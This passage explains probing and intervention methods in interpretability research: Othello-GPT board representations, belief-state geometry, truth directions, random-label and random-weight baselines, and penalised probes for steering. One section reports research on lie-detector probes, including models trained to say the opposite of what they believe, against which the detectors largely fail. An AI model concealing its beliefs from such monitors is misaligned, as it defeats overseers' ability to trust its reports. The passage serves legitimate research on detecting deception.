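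Both studies also changed the activations to test whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the two-layer probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then counted how many moves in the network's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves were missing. The edit reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02.

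Both interventions worked, but they can't show which description is right, because when black is about to move, turning a black disc white also turns it from "mine" to "yours". To separate the two descriptions, a researcher would have to change whose turn it is while leaving every disc's colour the same. Other evidence supports "mine" and "yours". Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's. The relative labels also suit the task, since they let the network use one rule for legal moves instead of one for each colour.

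Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". They also give the example of gravity, whose force depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a unit in a network held the squared distance, a researcher looking for distance would call the encoding nonlinear, while one looking for squared distance would call it linear.

### Whether the board amounts to a world model

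An undated *Case Study* of the Othello network objects that the term "world model" overstates the experimental results. The term suggests that the network plans, reasons about hypothetical positions and has a structured grasp of the game, but the experiments show only that a probe can read the board from the activations and that editing the represented board changes the predicted moves. The critique credits the first study with finding a linear representation, which came later, but the objection doesn't depend on this. The critique also says that the network might rely on cues that only correlate with the board, such as how recently someone played on a square.

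Garg's results answer part of this objection, since knowing who placed each disc is not enough to match the probe for "mine" and "yours". The legal moves still reveal a good deal about the board, so the network might compute only those moves and the probe might infer the board from them. But Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board with the earliest layer that gave the right legal moves. In roughly the first 30 moves of a game, the legal moves didn't appear before the board, which is hard to explain if the probe infers the board from them.

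Later in the game, the legal moves increasingly appeared before the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. That seems too simple for the second half of the game. The network still uses the board by then, because editing it in late positions reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for the same task, some of which don't need the whole board.

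They also found that linear probes could accurately identify which discs had just changed colour, which the network had not been trained to track. Subtracting the corresponding direction changed the predicted moves, though less cleanly than editing the board did. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and interventions that the network has a systematic understanding of Othello. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the network tracks the current board and uses it to find legal moves. This meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which covers only the present state. But the evidence gives no reason to think that the network plans, and planning would be of little use to a network trained on random games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan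 and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. Their study makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that the models plan.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine where the discs are. In many other situations, even an ideal observer would be uncertain about the state of the world given the available evidence. A network's activations might then match either the actual state or what an observer should believe about it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested which they match, using an artificial process called Mess3.

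Mess3 has three hidden states and produces a string of the symbols A, B and C, which is all an observer sees. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces a symbol. In the first state, this is A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. The second state favours B in the same way, and the third favours C.

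The observer's belief state is a list η of the probabilities of the three hidden states. For each symbol x there is a table T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and produces x. After seeing x, the observer should update to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the symbol A, the table is

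| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85. Suppose the observer starts with equal odds and sees an A. The columns total 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and multiplying gives a third of each. The results add up to a third, and dividing by that gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

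This belief is about the state that the process was in when it produced the A. The process may move before the next symbol, so the chance that it will then be in the first state is

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725

The chance for each of the other two is 0.11375. If the next symbol is B, the belief becomes roughly (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Seeing B before A swaps the first two numbers, so the order of the symbols matters. We can plot the beliefs that follow from all possible strings as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

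Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol in strings from Mess3. They fitted a linear map from 64 activations to each string's belief state. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, including when the team fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the strings, every point landed near the centre of the triangle.

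Suppose a researcher chose the actual hidden state as the target variable instead. After a first A, the process is in the first state 85% of the time. The network receives the same input in the other 15% of cases, so its activations are also the same. By this researcher's standard, the network would be wrong in those cases, but if its activations represent beliefs, it has assigned exactly the right odds. The fractal is good evidence that the activations represent beliefs, because a record of the most likely state would not need such fine differences. Shai and colleagues point out that in games such as Othello, each board corresponds to one belief state. Experiments on Othello therefore couldn't show whether a network tracks the world or an ideal observer's beliefs about it.

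With Mess3 alone, we can't tell whether the activations are matched to beliefs about the process's state or to predictions of the next symbol. The chance that the next symbol is A equals 0.11375 plus 0.65875 times the current belief in the first state, and the same holds for the other symbols. Any activations that map linearly to beliefs therefore also map linearly to next-symbol predictions. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the first random bit is next and one who knows that the second is next both give equal odds to 0 and 1, but they have different beliefs about what comes after that.

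In the network trained on this process, distances between activations corresponded much better to distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than to differences between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This seems to settle the question in favour of beliefs, although the match appeared only in the combined activations from all the layers, not in any single layer.

Even the term "belief state" involves a choice of description, because infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same strings with the same probabilities, and each has its own set of states to hold beliefs about. Shai and colleagues argue that networks should learn beliefs over the states of the smallest such process. Another researcher had built a transformer by hand that predicts the random-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear match depends on how these networks turned out after training.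 Testing whether the networks use the beliefs requires interventions.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studied transformers trained on Mess3. In one experiment, where the hidden state changed more often and the symbols were less reliable, the final-layer activations again matched the ideal observer's beliefs. But partway through the computation, after the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal. A researcher who probed only that point for ideal beliefs would have found a poor match, even though the attention step can be clearly interpreted as movement within the same triangle.

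These results are hard to extend to ordinary language. Shai and colleagues used three to five hidden states in their experiments. Natural text would have far more possible states than a layer has units, so a network could store its beliefs only in compressed form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for such geometry with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. But nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so even if a search finds a promising triangle, there are no known correct beliefs to compare it with.

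### What a "truth" direction follows

Researchers have also found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. Later probes generalise better than the ones Levinstein and Herrmann criticised in 2023, so it is more important to know what they track. "Paris is in France" is true, but most people also believe it and most texts on the subject assert it. A probe fitted only to statements like this could be tracking truth, common belief or what texts usually assert.

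A probe could also be tracking the wording of the statements. Garg checked this by training a simple classifier on the letters and words in each statement. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the classifier was right 97–99% of the time, so a probe's success on them is little evidence that it tracks anything beyond wording. A more informative test was to train the classifier on the number statements and test it on Spanish–English translations. It got 49% right, no better than chance, while published probes on activations got 97%. So these probes follow something that carries over between topics, unlike the wording.

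Negation shows that "truth" is not a single variable. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Their explanation uses two directions, t_G and t_P:

activations = average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τp is 1 whenever the statement without its "not" is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ and p are both −1 and τp is 1. The first direction tracks whether the statement is true, and the second tracks whether its affirmative version is true.

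The two always agree in affirmative statements and disagree in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will usually pick up a mixture of both. If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, the mixture t_G + t_P can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If they are at right angles but t_P is longer, the mixture ranks the false ones higher. As with the Othello discs, the researcher has to notice that a product of two variables is involved.

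In role-play, what a speaker in the text believes can differ from what is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with real-world facts from agreement with a context, which may be fictional. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had language models answer questions as 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They tested whether probes would still rank the answers the models give as ordinary assistants above the characters' false ones.

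Most probes did well at first, but they could have succeeded by detecting the instruction, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary one. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both kinds of answer after the character's instruction. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared the correct "(13)" with the false "[11]". The table gives the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B, so guessing would score 0.5.

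| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character's instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
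| Statements, plus questions where the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes largely followed obedience when obedience and truth conflicted. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this. It also tracked the assistant's usual answer when the model was playing a character, which suggests that the activations contain something closer to truth than most probes had found. But the researchers removed every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, so the true answer and the model's usual answer are always the same in their data, and the tests can't show which one the probe follows.

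*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The study fitted a truth direction on one language model, froze it, and applied it to versions of the model trained further on texts about different worlds. The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements in all 15 versions. If it also matches the world described in a version's training texts, then negating claims about that world should lower their scores, and negating claims about the three rival worlds should raise them. This happened in all 12 cases the study could test. The four worlds can't all be real, so in at least some of these models the direction must have matched the training texts rather than the truth.

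This fits the definition in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), where the "truth" that language models encode is consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. For most everyday facts, this definition agrees with actual truth. Popular misconceptions would be a better test of which one the activations match, especially misconceptions that a model repeats without being asked to play a role.

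A direction that follows the training texts still might not reveal a model's beliefs when the model has reason to hide them. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Probes that had worked when a prompt told a model to lie did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

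### Variables without a human name

In the Othello study, the better description was as easy to understand as the first. Other variables in a network may have no description that people can easily understand. Some researchers think a network's whole computation breaks down into directions, each standing for one concept that people can understand. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis and argue that it combines two separate claims. Even if a network computes entirely with directions, many of those directions might mean nothing to us.

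A program that repeats a step five times may keep count of the repetitions left. The count is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output, so a researcher who collected the inputs that made it high would have trouble guessing what it was. Some knowledge may not be stored in any variable. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of continuations favoured it, without any internal state that stands for the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation "tacit". A probe could find the program's choice of move but no separate variable for the reason.

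Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that no human concept adequately captures. They argue that there is room for a great many of these. A network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups, and with 300 states this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these divisions have no short description, but nearly all of them are arbitrary, like the lists of coin tosses in the previous section. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count a division as a representation only if the network reliably tracks something with it and uses it, so the calculation doesn't show that any xeno-representations exist.

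Their argument about research methods is more persuasive. To fit a probe, researchers need labels, and they can label only what they already have a concept for. Even when a method finds directions without labels, researchers often judge it by whether people can name the results. So it isn't surprising that they keep finding familiar concepts, and this is little evidence of what else is there. Barez and colleagues agree that researchers have underexplored concepts that matter to a model but match no human category.

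Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for a structure that recurs across many inputs and has consistent effects when researchers change it, before asking what it means. They imagine, for example, a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" describes all three, but perhaps only roughly. It would be hard to show that no human concept fits, because someone could always propose a better description later.

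*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for such cases, including one for the sentiment neuron, as a reminder that the unit may not track quite what people mean by sentiment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more optimistic and holds that, given the right explanation, people can understand a network's concepts even if they don't already share them. The switch to "mine" and "yours" supports this view, though it is an easy case because any Othello player already thinks in those terms.

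The best reply to the more sweeping doubts is that interventions on human concepts often work. When researchers edit a network's activations to change one disc on the Othello board, its predicted moves change as the rules require, even on boards that no legal game could produce. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the network's own variables had nothing to do with discs and squares. Pierucci and colleagues themselves accept that human concepts and a model's representations overlap substantially, as we should expect when the model learns mostly from human writing.

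But a successful intervention shows only that the human description fits the part of the computation that the researcher changed. In the second half of an Othello game, the network often finds the legal moves before the full board can be read from its activations. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it might combine whether a square is empty with whether the current player's discs surround it.

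## How a stated map is fitted and tested

After a researcher chooses a description of the world, a layer and a class of maps, fitting selects one of the infinitely many maps in that class. A good score for this map, called a probe, doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did and how much the network did. It also doesn't guarantee that the probe gives a useful direction for interventions. In one recent experiment, intervening along the direction given by the probe that decoded a quantity best had almost no effect on the network's output.

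### Random labels

A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on can score well without detecting any grammar in the activations. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so the probe only has to identify the word and output its usual label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurate a probe can be this way by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in ordinary grammatical labelling. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

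They tried this on ELMo, a language model released in 2018, and on a version of it whose layers had random weights.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| First layer | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
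| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its small advantage is poor evidence of anything nonlinear in ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3%. It reached 93.0% when each word instead followed an arbitrary rule such as "always attach to the last word in the sentence". Shrinking the hidden layer consistently made nonlinear probes more selective, but the usual precaution of randomly switching off some of the probe's inputs and units during fitting did not.

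Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The first layer has the higher accuracy, and earlier researchers took this to mean that it represents parts of speech better. But the first layer is also closer to the words themselves, which makes them easier for a probe to identify, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this could explain its higher accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it an odd standard for a task that requires attention to context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that worked by prompting the model got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones.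 This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations identify the word, so low selectivity can reflect the activations as much as the probe. Selectivity differs between ELMo's layers for the same reason.

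A control is more informative when it tests for the shortcut a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke every other connection between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. On average, the probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one was 0.284 higher in the Llama model and 0.263 higher in the Qwen model.

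### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism being studied, such as copies with random weights.

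Suppose a researcher makes B random copies, fits a probe to each in the same way, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the result, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies the smallest possible value is about 0.0099.

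The paper applied this test to three familiar kinds of result, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for sentiment on the language model BERT beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random copies at any layer. Random layers still pass on a scrambled version of the words, from which a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors that the model assigns to words before the first layer, and it is preserved even when the layers are random.

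The third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places and the small language model Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors, and about 38% after the last random layer. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was much too consistent to be chance. So most of the geographic information that a probe finds in this model was present before any layer had processed the name.

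The best choice of random network depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference to what the probe finds. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether training those layers made a difference. Comparing accuracy alone can miss what training changed. ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained layers, but 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer rely much less on recognising individual words.

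### The red triangle

A probe can pass both kinds of baseline and still report a quantity that the network never computes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of a network with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". Let r be 1 for red shapes and 0 for others, and let t be 1 for triangles and 0 for others. A linear probe can add the two:

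r + t = 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue square

With a threshold of 1.5, the probe identifies every red triangle and nothing else. But the network may process colour and shape separately throughout, in which case only the probe combines them into "red triangle".

Training the probe on random labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because a probe with two weights can memorise very little. Comparing the trained network with a random one might not reveal it either. If colour and shape are easier to read after training, the probe will do better on the trained network, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network learned to represent red triangles.

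The problem arises with more realistic variables too. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons in language models for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive and for particular sports. A probe could combine these neurons to detect living female footballers. They think a model would more naturally combine the three features than have a single neuron for all three.

One way to check is to reverse the probe. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish decoders, which predict a target variable from activations, from encoders, which predict the activations from one or more target variables. If "red" and "triangle" predict the activations as well as "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" do together, there is nothing left for the combined label to explain. In a layer that only adds a colour direction to a shape direction, changing a square to a triangle has the same effect whatever its colour:

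red triangle − red square = blue triangle − blue square

If the average activations break this rule consistently, that is some evidence that the network has formed the combination.

An encoder can also distinguish between target variables that a decoder can't. In the invented example of the three cities, linear decoders recover both longitude and newspaper mentions perfectly from the two activations. A straight-line fit that predicts the activations from longitude explains 87% of their variation, while one that predicts them from mentions explains 95%. Mentions therefore account for more of the layer's activity, though the network might still use only longitude.

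The choice of examples can also make a result look more specific than it is. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe fitted to politicians' names and random words may detect people in general, since few random words name anyone. They also found a neuron that almost perfectly distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random samples of other text, but paper titles made up less than half of everything that activated it. The rest were section titles, which are so rare in ordinary text that they had hardly affected the score.

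### Why the fitting rule changes the direction

Researchers often change activations along the direction given by a probe's weights. When they do, a small change to the fitting rule can matter more than anything discussed so far. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compare ordinary least squares, which minimises the probe's squared errors, with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights.

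To see what the penalty does, we can describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. Because they are uncorrelated, we can work out the weight on each direction separately. Let z_j be the position of example j along one such direction, and f_j its value of the target variable, both measured from their averages. The fitting rule chooses the weight w that minimises

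Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

where λ is the size of the penalty and the sum runs over all n examples. At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero:

Σ z_j (w z_j − f_j) + λw = 0

Dividing by n and solving for w gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance measures how the position along this direction varies with the target, and the variance measures how much the position varies. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. If the variance is tiny, even a tiny covariance can produce a large weight.

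Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and one direction has nothing to do with the target and a standard deviation of only 0.01. In an infinite sample its covariance with the target would be zero. In a real sample, chance typically gives it a covariance of about

0.01 × 1 / √8,000 = 0.00011

The variance is 0.01², or 0.0001, so the typical weight without a penalty is about 1.12. With a penalty of 10,000, λ/n is 1.25, and the weight falls to about 0.00009.

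By contrast, a useful direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target gets a weight of 0.25 without the penalty and 0.19 with it. The unpenalised probe therefore gives the useless direction more than four times as much weight as the useful one, while the penalised probe gives the useless direction almost no weight.

The error is hard to notice from the predictions because the activations vary so little along the useless direction. A weight of 1.12 on that direction typically changes the estimate by only 0.011, compared with 0.5 for the useful direction. But the probe's direction depends only on the weights, and a large language model's activations have thousands of components. With a few thousand useless directions like this one, the unpenalised probe would point almost at right angles to the useful direction.

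### Two tests by intervention

The formula shows how an unpenalised probe can go wrong. To test whether real probes do, Emneby and colleagues needed cases where they knew what a network should output after an intervention. They began with the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3, the process with three hidden states. Any belief about the hidden state implies exact probabilities for the next symbol, so the researchers could change the activations to encode a new belief and compare the network's predictions with the correct ones.

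The other case was the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", all about people born between 1900 and 1999, so that the next digit is the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year to the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name, at layer 8. Then they took pairs of people and gave one person's activations the value that the other's have along the probe's direction:

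change = (value for the other person − value for this person) × direction

If the direction encodes the birth year and the model uses it, replacing the value along that direction for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s should make the model answer "8". The researchers averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, and measured the squared distance between this average and the digit for the other person's decade.

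For reference, they also searched for the direction that worked best under such swaps, using the optimisation method with which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found a rotation for the same-or-different task. The table gives the average squared errors. The last column gives the angle between each direction and this reference direction. For Mess3, it gives the angle between planes, because beliefs about three states can vary in two dimensions.

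| Case | How they found the direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Probe without a penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Probe with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | Optimising interventions | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Birth years | Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Birth years | Probe with a penalty of 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
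| Birth years | Optimising interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both cases the unpenalised probe decoded best but was useless for interventions. For birth years, intervening with it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The penalised probe roughly halved this error and came close to the reference, although the fitting rule used no interventions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 26 degrees indicates a strong resemblance.

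This agreement is useful because optimising interventions can combine a signal that the network ignores with an unrelated direction that changes the output, as happened with the false "carry" variable in two-digit addition. The penalised probe was much less prone to this error because the researchers used interventions only to choose among a dozen or so penalty sizes.

Sampling noise explains much of the result for birth years. The researchers used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure their covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. About 11 would fall outside that range by chance, so many of the other 120 do vary with birth year.

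In Mess3, one component with practically no variance had 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Noise can't explain this, because the data included every possible string of up to eight symbols. Some small but real covariance must have produced the weight, and Emneby and colleagues don't try to explain where it came from. A tiny movement along this component takes the probe's estimate from one belief to another, so changing the belief this way hardly changes the activations.

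A larger push might have had some effect, but only by taking the activations outside their natural range. The researchers also tested whether the 100 components with the largest weights for birth year might work in combination, but even an optimised search among them found no direction that changed the decade.

Testing probes on new examples cannot replace interventions, because it does not always expose a bad probe. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the birth-year probes on 80% of the data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on that data to 0.38 on the rest, while the penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on new names would therefore have shown that the unpenalised probe was bad. On Mess3, however, the unpenalised probe still decoded new strings about ten times better than the penalised one.

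A penalised probe is biased towards directions with more variance, which isn't always an advantage. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the activations' covariance with the target, so a high-variance direction that is irrelevant to the target still gets little weight. In the birth-year data, the highest-variance component had about 6,700 times the variance of the penalised probe's direction, and the probe gave it little weight.

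The researchers fitted and tested on the same data, except in the 80/20 comparison of decoding errors. They also chose the penalty by its intervention error on that data, so the penalised probes' scores are probably a little too good. Their method requires knowing the correct output after an intervention, which is easy for a decade but not for something like a writer's sentiment. They tested only one large language model, and their theory covers continuous quantities, whereas most probes sort inputs into categories.

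The best results for birth years also left large errors. After taking square roots, the researchers found that the typical error fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the penalised probe and 2.5 with the reference. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth years the model doesn't know, since its answers were compared with the true decades.

### The best probe and the best push

Even a well-penalised probe may not give the best direction for an intervention, because its weights also have to cancel out other quantities mixed into the activations. Suppose one unit contains a review's favourability plus its length, another contains only its length, and favourability and length are unrelated. The best probe for favourability subtracts the second unit from the first, with weights (1, −1). But two reviews of the same length that differ in favourability differ only in the first unit,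 in the direction (1, 0). Moving the activations by (1, −1) raises favourability by two but also reduces length by one. A very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, which gives the direction (1, 0). These weights decode favourability less accurately, but moving the activations along them changes only favourability.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions in three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). The series began with the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, such as true and false answers, and each later direction allowed more for the variation within each group. Pushing activations further along a direction changes a model's output more, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences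 by the same amount.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best directions for changing the output were closer to the difference between averages than the best directions for decoding were. The best probe for truthfulness ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time, but adding its direction to the activations shifted the output towards true answers only 21–64% as strongly as adding the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best probe was about as effective as that difference. A direction between the two was more effective than either, but its advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for fitting and intervening.

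Researchers commonly choose a penalty by accuracy on new examples, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for their probes. If Sadeghi and Becker's result holds generally, a penalty chosen this way will be too small for interventions. But Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each direction moved the output, not whether the output ended up where it should. The direction that pushes the output most strongly towards true answers isn't necessarily the one that best matches what the model represents about truth.

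### Which evidence supports which claim

Researchers often use the same words for very different kinds of results. In *Position*, a paper on applying the standards of causal inference to research on language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels. Associational claims are about which things vary together. Interventional claims are about what happens, on average, when someone changes the activations. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened on a particular input if its activations had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level isn't enough to support a claim at the next.

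The main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, we may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we may say that the layer computes refusal for the kinds of request tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism. The table applies the same reasoning to birth years.

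| Claim about a language model | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year is decodable at this layer | A probe that does well on new names and beats suitable baselines | Whether the model uses the information |
| Changing this direction changes the decade that the model gives | Swaps between many pairs of people | Whether this holds for other prompts, and whether other directions work too |
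| With this change, the model would have given a different decade for this person | A rerun of the same prompt, with a statement of what else stays fixed | Whether this holds for anyone else |
| This is the direction that the model uses for birth year | Swaps that also work in other prompts, and tests that exclude rival quantities and other routes | Whether a better description exists |

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are especially hard to verify. The problem seems less serious for networks than for people, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt as often as necessary, while a doctor can't give the same patient a different treatment on the same day. It is harder to decide what should stay fixed during the rerun. If later layers hold a second copy of the birth year, the result depends on whether the researcher changes that copy too.

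Claims that a mechanism is the only one need care. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still has the right value. A researcher who tested only by removal could conclude that the network needs neither unit, or that whichever unit she kept was the whole mechanism. But when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network uses both. We can easily find the right intervention here because we know how the network works, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible mechanisms.

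Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. This estimate is rough because it depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, and some researchers may mean only "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

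### A claim about birth years, written out

We can use the birth-year study to spell out the claim "Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years" almost completely. The table gives the longer version and marks which parts Emneby and colleagues supplied.

| Part of the claim | Full statement | Supplied by the study? |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | The person's true year of birth, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | Yes |
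| Inputs covered | Names of people born from 1900 to 1999, in the prompt "[name] was born in 19" | Yes |
| Layer and token | Layer 8, at the last token of the name | Yes |
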